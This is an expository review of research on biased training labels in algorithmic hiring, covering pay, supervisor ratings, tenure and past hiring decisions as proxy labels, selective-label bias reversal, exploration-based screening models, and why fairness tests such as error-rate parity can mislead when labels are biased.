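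Gender is similarly hard to remove from real résumés. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms and matched men and women with similar skills, education and experience. A simple model based on word counts identified gender with an AUC of 85%. Removing names, gendered words and hobbies reduced this to 75%, but a more sophisticated language model still reached 82% on the same text. Deleting the 10,000 most revealing terms lowered the language model's AUC to 72%, and further deletions eventually made it harder to predict which applicants got a callback. These figures may overstate how well the deletions worked, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the language model afterwards, and a retrained model might have found other clues.

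Software can also add gender cues to résumés. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under men's and women's names. Even after removing the names and neutralising gendered job titles, the researchers could still tell the two sets apart, with AUCs of 75% to 92% for the three main models. One of the strongest clues was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. Whether the name was Turkish or German left almost no trace in the text.

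Leaks like these matter only if they affect decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés differed only in languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. The models tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. But the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

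Orthogonalisation, a more mathematical remedy, changes the embedding itself so that it carries no information about gender. If it works completely, any selection rule based on the embedding will select men and women at equal rates (demographic parity). This is a drawback if women are the stronger applicants, because the method removes their advantage along with the bias. Isley and colleagues did not test it for this reason. In practice, it may also remove very little gender information. When Parasurama and Sedoc used word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted this way, the AUC for predicting gender fell only from 68% to 67%.

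Marginalisation leaves the embedding unchanged, scores both the male and the female version of each application, and takes a weighted average, so changing the stated gender doesn't affect the score. But in the admissions data, this method selected substantially fewer women than the best alternative, and a less academically prepared class. Isley and colleagues trace the problem to the 0.67-point lead that female versions had when the labels were unbiased. They think the embeddings missed some relevant strengths that were more common among women, and that signs of gender partly made up for this. Averaging the two versions removed that compensation.

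### Scoring applicants on chosen criteria

Isley and colleagues propose starting instead with only the information that experts consider relevant. They worked with the programme's admissions staff to list 396 criteria: 335 on academic record, such as grades in microeconomics, 39 on letters of recommendation, 14 on essays and 8 on work history. A language model assessed every application on each criterion, and the results formed a "rubric embedding" that replaced the text embeddings. The researchers then trained a model on the same biased scores as before.

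The rubric model gave male and female versions almost the same score at every level of bias. It also selected the most gender-balanced and best-qualified groups of the methods compared. Women's share of the top fifth stayed stable even when the bias was large.

The researchers also trained a model on the text embeddings and the criteria together. It predicted the biased scores better than a model trained on the criteria alone, but it predicted the true scores worse, as the theorem implies. Admissions officers based their scores almost entirely on things the criteria covered, so among applicants with the same criteria, the text provided almost no information about true scores, and C was close to zero. The text still helped to predict the biased scores because it revealed gender, so V was positive and the error in predicting true scores grew.

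These results are encouraging, but the test favored the method because the injected bias depended only on gender, which the criteria left out. Real label bias can also depend on things that belong on a reasonable list of criteria. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If more women than men do it, and the scores are biased against women, a model may learn to give public service too little weight. A model trained on pay could similarly underrate applicants who took career breaks or worked in a low-paying sector.

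The criteria also had an advantage because the officers whose scores counted as the truth had advised on the list, so it was likely to capture what they valued. An employer wants to predict job performance, and a list that matches its recruiters' opinions may miss what makes someone good at the job. Drawing up the list takes a lot of expert time, and the evidence so far comes from one programme in one year.

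### Missing information and Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case of gendered scores in hiring is an experimental tool at Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models looked for about 50,000 terms. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

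The usual explanation for why Amazon's models marked down résumés containing the word "women's" is that Amazon had favoured men in the past and the models learned to do the same. Isley and colleagues point out that missing information could produce the same pattern even if the labels were fair. Suppose Amazon had good reason to prefer engineers with a certain kind of experience, more of the male applicants had it, and the models could not detect it. Men would then have done better on average than women whose résumés looked the same to the models. The word "women's" would predict a worse outcome, and the models would mark down every woman who used it, including those with the right experience.

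Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the same mechanism with a college that stops reading application essays. If students from poor schools are less likely to write strong essays, attending a poor school then becomes a sign of a weaker essay. They cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after these laws took effect, perhaps because employers began to treat race as a sign of a record they could no longer see. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) makes the similar point that removing features closely related to group can widen disparities if the predictions become less informative.

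The small number of women in Amazon's files is another possible cause, but experiments by Ceccon and colleagues suggest that it matters less than people often assume. Removing all women from the X-ray training data widened the gap in detection rates from 1 to 6 percentage points, while mislabelling all of women's positive cases widened it to 48. However, they did not test résumé screening.

Dastin's sources said that Amazon's models gave little weight to common programming skills and often recommended unqualified people, which suggests that the models were missing important information. But Dastin does not report what outcome the models learned to predict, so we cannot judge from the public facts how biased the labels were.

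The right remedy depends on whether relevant information is missing or the label is biased. If information is missing, the builder should add it. In the admissions data, adding the criteria to the text embeddings removed almost all of the 0.67-point gap that appeared with unbiased labels. But if the label is biased, adding features can make predictions worse. Amazon's engineers edited the models to treat "women's" and similar terms neutrally. This would not have fixed either problem, because the models could still use thousands of other words that differ between men's and women's résumés.

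## Hires, ratings and job tenure: the labels employers have used instead of pay

As with Amazon's résumé tool, outsiders seldom learn which outcome a hiring model predicts, because most companies keep this private, according to *Hiring as Exploration*. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examines what vendors do disclose. The researchers started with 322 recruiting companies and narrowed them to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments and described them in enough detail to study. The products included questionnaires, games and automatically scored video interviews. In April 2019 the researchers searched each vendor's website for the outcome its assessment predicted, the data it used and any evidence that it worked.

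Eight of the 18 vendors built assessments from the client's own employee data, so the label could change from one client to the next. Raghavan and colleagues give sales revenue, annual review scores and grit as examples of what an assessment might predict. Another seven vendors tailored their product to the employer without using its data, and three did not say. Only five mentioned validation, meaning evidence that the scores predict what they should, and two of those merely claimed to have done it. By contrast, 15 mentioned bias or legal compliance.

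Later disclosures are patchy. Pin lists the outcomes the industry usually uses for training, but not those used for any particular product. Shafiq's study of insurance agents, however, names its outcome.

### Past hiring decisions

The easiest label to find is the employer's past decision on whether to interview an applicant, make an offer or hire. Every applicant has this label, including those the employer rejected. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) cites several papers that describe it as a common label for automating hiring.

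A hiring decision records a recruiter's opinion, often a hasty one. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a study of software hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Opinions also vary for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, points to research on how the weather and sports results affect people's decisions. These errors average out with enough data, but discrimination does not. In a large experiment by Kline and colleagues, also cited in *Hiring as Exploration*, recruiters across a range of firms and industries discriminated against Black applicants. A model trained on those recruiters' decisions would tend to discriminate too.

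Pay has one clear advantage over hiring decisions as a label. The lift company sets a technician's third-year pay after seeing the technician work, but it decides whom to hire before seeing any work at all. On the other hand, seniority and union scales affect pay but not hiring decisions. Hiring does depend on the number of vacancies and, if the label is "hired" rather than "received an offer", on the applicant's choice. An excellent technician who turns down an offer then gets the same label as one who failed the interview.

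### Supervisor ratings

A performance rating usually comes from someone who has seen the employee's work. Researchers measure how much it depends on the rater by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same person. For years the standard estimate of this correlation was about 0.52, as *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* notes. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and estimated it at 0.65, with lower agreement about managers (0.57) than about other staff (0.68). Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, also arrived at 0.65, using only 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee. The correlation was 0.67 for ratings made for research and 0.60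 for those made in the ordinary course of business, which are the kind an employer would have as training data.

If two supervisors' errors are unrelated, a correlation of 0.60 between their ratings means that 60% of the variation in ratings reflects something both of them see. A single rating has a correlation of √0.60, or 0.77, with this shared part. In the personnel records of six firms, pay and ratings had correlations of 0.10 to 0.40. Dividing these by 0.77 gives a correlation between pay and the shared part of about 0.13 to 0.52. By this test, a rating is a better label than pay, but the test favours ratings because it treats whatever supervisors agree on as the truth, and two supervisors can share a prejudice.

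Men's and women's ratings differ little on average. Joshi and colleagues found men very slightly ahead, while Roth and Purvis (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Group Differences for Measures of Job Performance*, found women ahead by 0.11 standard deviations, with a range across most settings from 0.33 in women's favour to 0.12 in men's. Ratings can still be biased in particular workplaces. *Evaluating gender biases on actual job performance of real people* found little overall bias in field studies that compared men and women in similar positions, but a bias towards men where all the raters were men.

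The racial gap is larger. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) combined ratings and personnel records and found that White workers averaged 0.27 standard deviations higher than Black workers. If performance follows a bell curve, the average White worker would rank above 61% of Black workers. The gap was widest on measures that depend heavily on cognitive skills.

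A gap in ratings may come from supervisors' prejudice, from real differences in the work, or from differences in the training and assignments that employers give people. The best evidence of prejudice is that raters favour their own race. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, found this for both White and Black raters, though only 14 studies had Black raters and 74 had White raters. In field studies, race affected ratings more where Black workers were a small part of the workforce. Other results suggest that prejudice is not the whole explanation. In a study by Waldman and Avolio that McKay and McDaniel describe, the gap largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for cognitive ability, education and experience. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, which combined 25 studies, found that ratings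 followed measured work performance more closely for Black workers than for White workers.

Even the rating scale can affect racial gaps in ratings and pay. HR Dive describes a service whose customers rated its contractors from one to five. Non-White workers earned 91 cents for each dollar White workers earned. When the service switched to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the racial gap in top marks almost disappeared, and workers who joined after the change had no racial gap in earnings for the same job. The error in ratings had carried over into pay, so using pay as the label would not have avoided it.

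### When performance and "potential" disagree

Many large employers ask supervisors to rate both past performance and future potential. The rating of potential seems closer to what a hiring model should predict. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied both ratings for 29,809 management-track employees of a North American retail chain. Supervisors rated each employee low, medium or high on each scale, which gave a grid of nine boxes.

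Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating, but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating and 12% more likely to get the lowest potential rating. They were also 13% less likely to be promoted, and their lower potential ratings accounted for up to half of that gap. Women held 56% of entry-level field jobs at the chain, but only 35% of store manager jobs and 14% of district manager jobs.

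Women's later performance did not justify their lower potential ratings. Among employees with the same two ratings, women received higher performance ratings than men the following year, whether or not they had been promoted. Their supervisors still gave them lower ratings for potential.

Benson and colleagues think it unlikely that supervisors inflated women's performance ratings, perhaps to soften the lack of promotion, because the chain did not show employees their ratings and a better performance rating helped women's chances of promotion as much as men's. Among employees whose sales were recorded, women also did better on sales.

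Benson, Li and Shue (2025), summarizing the final version of the study in *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, attribute supervisors' underrating of women's potential to stereotyping and a wish to keep people who might leave. Men were more likely than women to quit after the chain passed them over for promotion. Supervisors knew this and gave men high potential ratings partly to keep them.

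A builder who chose potential ratings because they concern future performance would therefore have picked the worse of the two labels for women. Using pay as the label instead would introduce much of the same error. The chain tied salaries closely to job level, and differences in job level accounted for about 70% of its gender pay gap, so a low potential rating would later show up as low pay.

When Benson and colleagues simulated promotions that ignored both potential ratings and gender, the gender gap in promotions nearly closed, but the people promoted had lower expected performance. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings closed the gap and improved expected performance. The potential ratings contained both useful information and bias, as does pay.

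### Length of stay

Tenure, or length of stay, can be calculated from payroll start and end dates without anyone's judgment. Employers care about it because replacing people is expensive, and an employer that mainly wants to reduce turnover can treat tenure as the target outcome itself. Tenure is much weaker as a label for performance, because people leave for opposite reasons. The lift company may fire one technician for bad repairs and lose another to a rival offering more money.

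Tenure and pay can rank the same people in opposite orders. If a technician leaves after ten months for a job that pays 20% more, the move counts as a failure in a model of 12-month retention and a success in a model of later pay. Since men are more likely than women to move to better-paying employers as they get older, replacing pay with tenure could turn an error that favours men into one that favours women.

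At the retail chain, women were less likely to leave than men. Low-performing men left at higher rates than either high-performing men or low-performing women, so leaving was a better sign of poor performance among men than among women. Using retention as the label would therefore count a larger share of weak female managers than of weak male managers as successes.

The error could easily go in a different direction elsewhere. Tenure depends on how an employer treats people, and if a branch gives its minority technicians the worst shifts, they will probably leave sooner. Their short tenure then counts as poor performance, even though the branch caused it, and a model trained on that label gives higher scores to applicants who resemble the technicians who stayed.

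A technician who joined eight months ago and still works there has neither passed nor failed a 12-month retention test. If the builder counts such people as failures, the model will give lower scores to applicants with traits that have become more common among recent hires, such as a new qualification. If the company has recently begun to recruit more women, the model will score women lower. Leaving recent hires out avoids this error but makes the data older.

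### Measured output

In some jobs, employers can count what each person produces, such as sales, repairs or lines of code. This count is closer to performance than any of the other labels because it records the work rather than someone's reaction to it. But it usually covers only part of the job, and it depends on what the employer gives people to work with. A technician assigned to new lifts may finish six repairs a day, while a better one assigned to 40-year-old lifts finishes four.

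Counts also get worse as measures when people know they matter. The company in Cowgill's study tracked the lines of code each programmer added and deleted but did not reward programmers for them, partly because that would have encouraged deliberately inefficient code. An employer that announced it was training a hiring model on lines of code would have a similar problem if its programmers cared about the result.

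If prejudiced supervisors caused the racial gap in ratings, we would expect a smaller gap in measured output. The earlier studies that McKay and McDaniel review disagree on whether it is smaller. Chung-Yan and Cronshaw found a gap of 0.12 standard deviations in objective measures and 0.30 in subjective ones, while J. K. Ford and colleagues found nearly equal gaps of 0.21 and 0.20. For the quantity of work produced, Philip Roth and colleagues found a larger gap in objective measures (0.32) than in ratings (0.09), but from only three and five samples respectively. The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Gaps in job knowledge tend to be larger on tests than in ratings, while gaps in counts of units produced or complaints are small by either method.

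Measured output leaves out several things that distort pay as a measure of performance, such as seniority raises and the firm pay premium. It is still distorted when employers assign work unequally, for example by keeping one group away from the best machines.

### How selective labels arise

An employer has ratings, tenure and output data only for people it hired. To see how this affects a model, suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the lift company with identical résumés. In each group, 30 are calm in the interview and have a 90% chance of succeeding in the job, 40 are average and have a 60% chance, and 30 are nervous and have a 30% chance. Each group therefore has 60 potential successes.

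Interviewers can see who is calm, but nobody records it. They hire anyone from A who has at least an even chance of success, which means the 70 calm and average applicants. They dislike B and hold its applicants to a higher standard, so they hire only the 30 who are calm. Of the 70 people hired from A, 51 succeed, or 73%. Of the 30 hired from B, 27 succeed, or 90%.

The builder now trains a model on the 100 people the company hired. The model predicts that people with this résumé will succeed 73% of the time if they come from A and 90% of the time if they come from B. Both figures are too high, since the true rate among applicants is 60%, and the figure for B is further off because the interviewers were harder on B. When new applicants have the same résumé, the model ranks those from B first.

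Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They proved that the more biased the decision-makers were against a group, the more a model trained in this way favours that group. The prediction for people who got through is

average performance for that résumé + average unrecorded advantage of those above the bar

Raising the bar doesn't change the first term, and it either increases the second or leaves it the same. Conversely, if the company had set a lower bar for B to hire more of them, the model would score B lower than A.

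Everything depends on which label the builder uses and which people are in the data.

| What the model learns to predict | Score for A | Score for B | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, using only people the company hired | 73% | 90% | B |
| Whether the company hired the applicant | 70% | 30% | A |
| Success, counting everyone the company rejected as a failure | 51% | 27% | A |

The last two rows show the familiar case of a model inheriting bias from the people who made the earlier decisions. Rambachan and Roth proved that a model trained to predict hiring decisions inherits this bias, and they add that treating rejected applicants as failures can have the same effect.

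Bias reversal has three main conditions. Outcomes must be missing for the people the decision-makers rejected. The decision-makers must discriminate by setting a higher bar for one group, whether from dislike or because they misjudge the costs of hiring its members. And they must know something useful about applicants that is not in the data. Rambachan and Roth also assume a large amount of data, no correction for the missing outcomes, and a model that includes each person's group as an input. Without that input, the lift company's model would give everyone with this résumé the same score, 78%, whether they were in group A or B. Other kinds of discrimination, such as relying on stereotypes, may lead to different results.

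They also assume that the label itself is unbiased, which makes the result hard to apply to pay. Suppose the label is high pay, and all the successful technicians from A get it but only two-thirds of those from B do. The score for B falls from 90% to 60%, and the model favours A again. The higher bar raises B's score and the lower pay reduces it, so a builder who knows only that the company discriminated cannot tell which group the model will favour.

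Rambachan and Roth illustrated their theory with simulations based on police stops in New York, so we don't yet know how often bias reversal happens in hiring. It may occur at the retail chain, where women who only just won promotion later got better performance ratings than men who only just won it, as one would expect if women had faced a higher bar. A model trained on the ratings of promoted managers might then favour women. Bias reversal also requires recruiters to select on unrecorded information, however, and those at the firm studied in *Hiring as Exploration* seem not to have done so. The firm assigned résumés to recruiters at random. If strict recruiters had been using unrecorded information, the applicants they chose should have done better in later interviews than those chosen by lenient recruiters, but they did not.

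### An algorithm that overruled recruiters

Cowgill tested a hiring model in a field experiment at a large company that was recruiting software engineers. The label was whether the company had offered the applicant a job. Engineers trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications, with more than a million variables for each, mostly words from the résumé. They did not adjust for the company having interviewed only some of these people, so applicants whose applications recruiters had rejected unread counted as failures, as in the last row of the table above.

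Over roughly a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applications and approved the 800 or so that it gave at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random draw then sent half of these straight to an interview and left the other half to the recruiters. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters on their own interviewed about 50% of the applicants the model had approved. The coin flip raised that to about 80%, and most of the rest had withdrawn. The additional interviews went to approved applicants whom recruiters would have turned down. Cowgill divided the increase in offers by the increase in interviews to find how often these applicants received offers. The result was 37%, which implies that the 30-point increase in interviews raised the offer rate by about 11 points.

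These applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than applicants whom the model and the recruiters both liked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judging by measures such as lines of code. They more often came from less prestigious colleges or lacked referrals and experience, and they included more women and racial minorities. (The March 2020 draft still has blanks where some of the comparison rates belong, so the 14% is less certain than the design of the experiment would suggest.)

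Cowgill attributes the surprising success of such a crude label to recruiters' inconsistency. Suppose one kind of applicant passes interviews 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, but biased recruiters usually prefer the second kind. In each of 100 rounds, they choose between one applicant of each kind. If they pick the stronger kind 30 times, the data will contain 18 offers to that kind (30 × 60%) and 14 to the weaker kind (70 × 20%). Because the stronger kind has more offers, the model picks it every time. If the recruiters pick the stronger kind only 20 times, the data will contain 12 offers to it and 16 to the weaker kind. The model then never picks the stronger kind, so it does worse than the recruiters.

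A model can thus improve on biased recruiters if their choices are inconsistent enough to give the other group some chances. It will still understate the difference, since in the first case the stronger kind is three times as likely to pass but gets only 29% more offers. Cowgill also shows that no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will help if interviewers mark one group down severely enough, which would be label bias in the interview result itself.

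A model's accuracy on past hiring data is a poor guide to whether it improves on recruiters' decisions. Accuracy is highest when recruiters were consistent, and the model then mostly reproduces their decisions. Looking at which traits the model rewards can also mislead, because a model that gives inexperienced applicants lower scores may still help them if recruiters had been marking them down even more.

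The experiment measured success mainly by the company's own interviews. Interviewers did not know how an applicant had reached them, but they could see who the applicant was, so any prejudice they had would affect both the label and the test. The productivity figures are somewhat reassuring, though lines of code are only a rough measure. The experiment also covered only one job in one location, and it does not establish how the roughly 98% of applicants the model did not approve would have done if the company had interviewed them all.

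### Choosing applicants in order to learn about them

An ordinary hiring model selects the applicants with the best predicted outcomes, so it collects actual outcomes only for people like them. If its data include few successful applicants of some kind, it may never select enough of them to correct its predictions. *Hiring as Exploration* tests a remedy on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants but under 5% of the hires.

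Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman built two models with the same label, whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Unlike Cowgill's engineers, they did not count people without an interview as failures. One model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus that was larger when the prediction was less certain. For example, it would rank an applicant with a predicted chance of 16% and a bonus of 12 points above one with a chance of 20% and a bonus of 3. Both models updated their predictions as results came in.

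| Who chose the applicants | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose better than the recruiters by this measure, and both chose more women. But the ordinary model cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The share of interviews that led to a hire was 5 points lower with the exploring model than with the ordinary one. The exploring model had no target for diversity. It favoured unfamiliar combinations of education, work history and background, which were more common among applicants from small groups. Without race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, it still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did, though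 it also chose more Asian applicants.

The company never used either model. Many of the applicants the models chose had never been interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated how they would have done from similar applicants who had. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants of one kind, each of those interviewed stood in for ten. This works only if recruiters knew nothing important that the data left out, which is plausible here because they decided from résumés alone. Two other methods, one using the random assignment of résumés to recruiters, also favoured the models. The exploring model could learn only from those of its choices whom the company had interviewed, so it had less chance to explore than it would in use.

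Exploration addresses missing outcomes but doesn't correct a biased label. If interviewers at this company underrated Black applicants, the exploring model would collect more of those unfair results and learn them more precisely. Likewise, if the label were pay, hiring a wider range of technicians would only teach the lift company's model more exactly what the company pays each kind. Li and colleagues checked whether being hired was a good stand-in for performance by looking at the few new employees who had received ratings or promotions. Both models' scores tracked these outcomes more closely than did the scores of a model that imitated recruiters. But the estimates were noisy because so few employees had ratings, and an August 2020 draft of *Hiring as Exploration* says there were too few to train a model on performance.

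## How fairness tests fail when the label is biased

Employers and auditors often check a hiring model by comparing its results for two groups. Most of these checks need a label to identify the people the model wrongly rejected. If that label is pay, bias in pay affects the check as well as the model.

| Test | What must be equal across groups | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people the model accepts | No |
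| Error-rate parity | The share of good performers it rejects, and the share of poor performers it accepts | Yes |
| Predictive parity | The share of accepted people who are good performers | Yes |

Researchers also call error-rate parity "equalized odds". *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes demographic parity as convenient because it does not depend on the true outcome, which is hard to define and measure for job applicants.

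### A model that looks fair when judged by pay

Suppose the lift company tests its model on 100 technicians from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group do good work. In group A, all the good technicians have high pay and all the bad ones have low pay. In group B, 20 of the 50 good technicians have low pay. The model accepts 80% of technicians with high pay and 20% of those with low pay, and it cannot distinguish B's underpaid good technicians from B's bad ones.

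| Technicians | Group A | Accepted from A | Group B | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, high pay | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Good work, low pay | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Poor work, low pay | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 38 |

The company has only pay records, so its test counts everyone with high pay as a good performer and everyone with low pay as a poor one. These labels are correct for everyone in group A but wrong for 20 people in group B.

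| | Group A | Group B, judged by pay | Group B, judged by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians accepted | 50% | 38% | 38% |
| Good technicians rejected | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Poor technicians accepted | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Accepted technicians who are good | 80% | 63% | 74% |

The model achieves exact error-rate parity when judged by pay, but when judged by performance it rejects 44% of group B's good technicians and only 20% of group A's. The difference comes from 16 people in group B who do good work for low pay. The model rejected them, and the company's test counts all 16 rejections as correct.

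Measured against pay, the model fails predictive parity, but this result is misleading. Only 63% of the people it accepts from B have high pay, compared with 80% from A, so it seems too lenient towards B. If the company responded by raising the acceptance threshold for B, it would reject even more of B's good technicians. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that predictive parity, unlike error rates, depends on how common good performers are in each group. Pay makes them look rarer in B than they are (30% instead of 50%).

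Demographic parity gives the right warning in this case, because the selection-rate ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, below the usual warning level of 0.8.

A worse label can even make a model look fairer. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the labels in several image datasets and compared how well models outlined objects for different groups. When they raised the level of corruption in one dataset from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. They call this the "biased ruler effect".

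Those researchers could see the true gap because they still had the original labels. Ceccon and colleagues likewise added errors only to their training data, not their test data. An employer that uses pay because it has no record of performance has no correct labels with which to measure the true gap.

### Calculating how wrong a test could be

An auditor without clean labels can still use a sensitivity analysis to find out how much a result depends on label errors. The auditor assumes that the label is wrong for a certain number of people and calculates every result that would then be possible.

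Take group B again, but suppose the auditor sees only pay. Of the 30 technicians with high pay, the model accepted 24 and rejected 6. Of the 70 with low pay, it accepted 14. Let h be the number of good technicians whom pay misses, and a the number of those whom the model accepted. Then

share of good technicians rejected = (6 + h − a) / (30 + h)

The auditor picks a value for h and tries every possible value of a. The same reasoning gives ranges for the other measures.

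| Good technicians in B whom pay misses | Good technicians rejected | Poor technicians accepted | Accepted technicians who are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 63% |
| 5 | 17–31% | 14–22% | 63–76% |
| 10 | 15–40% | 7–23% | 63–89% |
| 20 | 24–52% | 0–28% | 63–100% |

The model rejects 20% of good technicians in group A. If pay misses just 5 good technicians in group B, the auditor can no longer tell which group's good technicians the model rejects more often. If pay misses 20, the auditor can tell that it is group B's, because the model rejects at least 24% of them. The model accepts 38% of group B in every row.

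*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) developed an early version of this analysis for the risk-scoring tools that American judges use. Developers test these tools against arrests instead of crimes, and everyone in the dispute over one such tool, COMPAS, judged it by arrests too. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Critics of the report replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Other researchers then proved that a tool cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates when rearrest rates differ between groups.

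Fogliato and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the police miss some white reoffenders but no Black ones. If the missing reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, the two groups would reoffend at the same rate. Even then, the racial gaps in error rates grew for most ways of distributing the missing reoffenders. The tool's AUC for white defendants was about 0.69 when measured by arrests, but depending on which defendants were the missing reoffenders, it could have been anywhere from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.84.

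A few wrong labels could reverse the result of a fairness test in either direction. COMPAS passed a test of whether Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate. It would have failed if 20 more white defendants, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being caught. Fogliato and colleagues also built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders. If 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, the tool could have passed the same test.

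### A general method and 14 datasets

Fogliato and colleagues had to work out new algebra for each measure. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) showed how to get the ranges by computer for many measures and kinds of error. One of its examples is a company that scores applicants by their predicted performance reviews and then uses other employees' reviews to check that the scores are fair.

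The auditor first draws a causal diagram of how the recorded label could differ from the true outcome. For a proxy label, arrows run to the label from the true outcome, the person's group and, optionally, the person's features. The auditor then sets a limit on the error, such as "at most 5% of labels are wrong", and adds any other known facts, such as that nobody who does poor work has high pay. Software searches all the causal models that fit the diagram, the limit and the data, and returns the lowest and highest possible values of the fairness measure.

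This search is feasible because a person's group, label and prediction each take only a few values, so they can depend on one another in only a finite number of ways. The auditor doesn't need the résumés. If the software stops before finding the exact answer, the range it returns may be too wide but will not be too narrow.

The same method works when people are missing from the data or when an organisation's own actions change the outcome. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default.

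Fawkes and colleagues examined datasets that researchers often use to study fairness, to see how common these problems are. They report that 69% of 14 datasets had a proxy label. Their appendix gives a slightly different figure, marking 9 of the 12 datasets that involve a real decision (75%). Both figures depend on their judgement about what each dataset's users would want to know, and the datasets are not a sample of systems in use. One of the datasets they marked as having a proxy label concerns promotions at work.

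They then trained 18 models on each dataset, with each of three model types adjusted to satisfy each of six fairness measures. For increasing amounts of error, they calculated how unfair each model could really be by the measure it was supposed to satisfy. Demographic parity was the most robust. Equal rates of wrongly accepted people and equal rates of wrongly rejected people were less robust. Error-rate parity did worse than either because it takes the larger of the two gaps. Predictive parity was the most fragile on average. On the Adult dataset of census incomes, 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were enough for a model adjusted for error-rate parity to be as unfair as the measure allows.

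The order of fragility varied between datasets. In the promotions data, for instance, the most fragile measures tended to be the share of good candidates rejected and a version of predictive parity calculated for rejected people. All of these results are worst cases, so they show what is possible given the data, not what is likely.

An auditor can narrow the range by assuming more. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the measured share of good people rejected is exactly right if the label never overrates anyone and if, among good people in the same group, its errors are unrelated to the model's predictions. If pay misses 10 good technicians in group B, these conditions imply that the model accepted 8 of them, the same 80% rate as for good technicians with high pay. The model then rejected 8 of the 40 good technicians in the group, which matches the measured 20%.

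The second condition is unlikely to hold for a model trained on pay. Such a model gives lower scores to résumés from a low-paying branch, so it will tend to reject the same good technicians whose pay understates their performance. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible, so that they can see which later assumption produces a reassuring answer.

### Why equal selection rates may be the wrong goal

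Errors in the label cannot change a measure of demographic parity, because the measure doesn't use a label. But an employer still has to decide whether it should aim for equal selection rates.

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor if performance really differs between two groups of applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group would do the job well and 40 of 100 from another. A model that accepted exactly those 100 people would violate demographic parity because it would accept 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

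Demographic parity also doesn't require an employer to choose the best people within each group, a drawback that *The Price of Diversity* (2021) describes for student admissions. The lift company could equalise its selection rates by using the model for group A and picking 50 people from group B at random. About 25 of those 50 would be good technicians, compared with 40 of the 50 from A. The company would pass the test but hire fewer good technicians from B than it could have, and it might then conclude that people from B are worse at the job.

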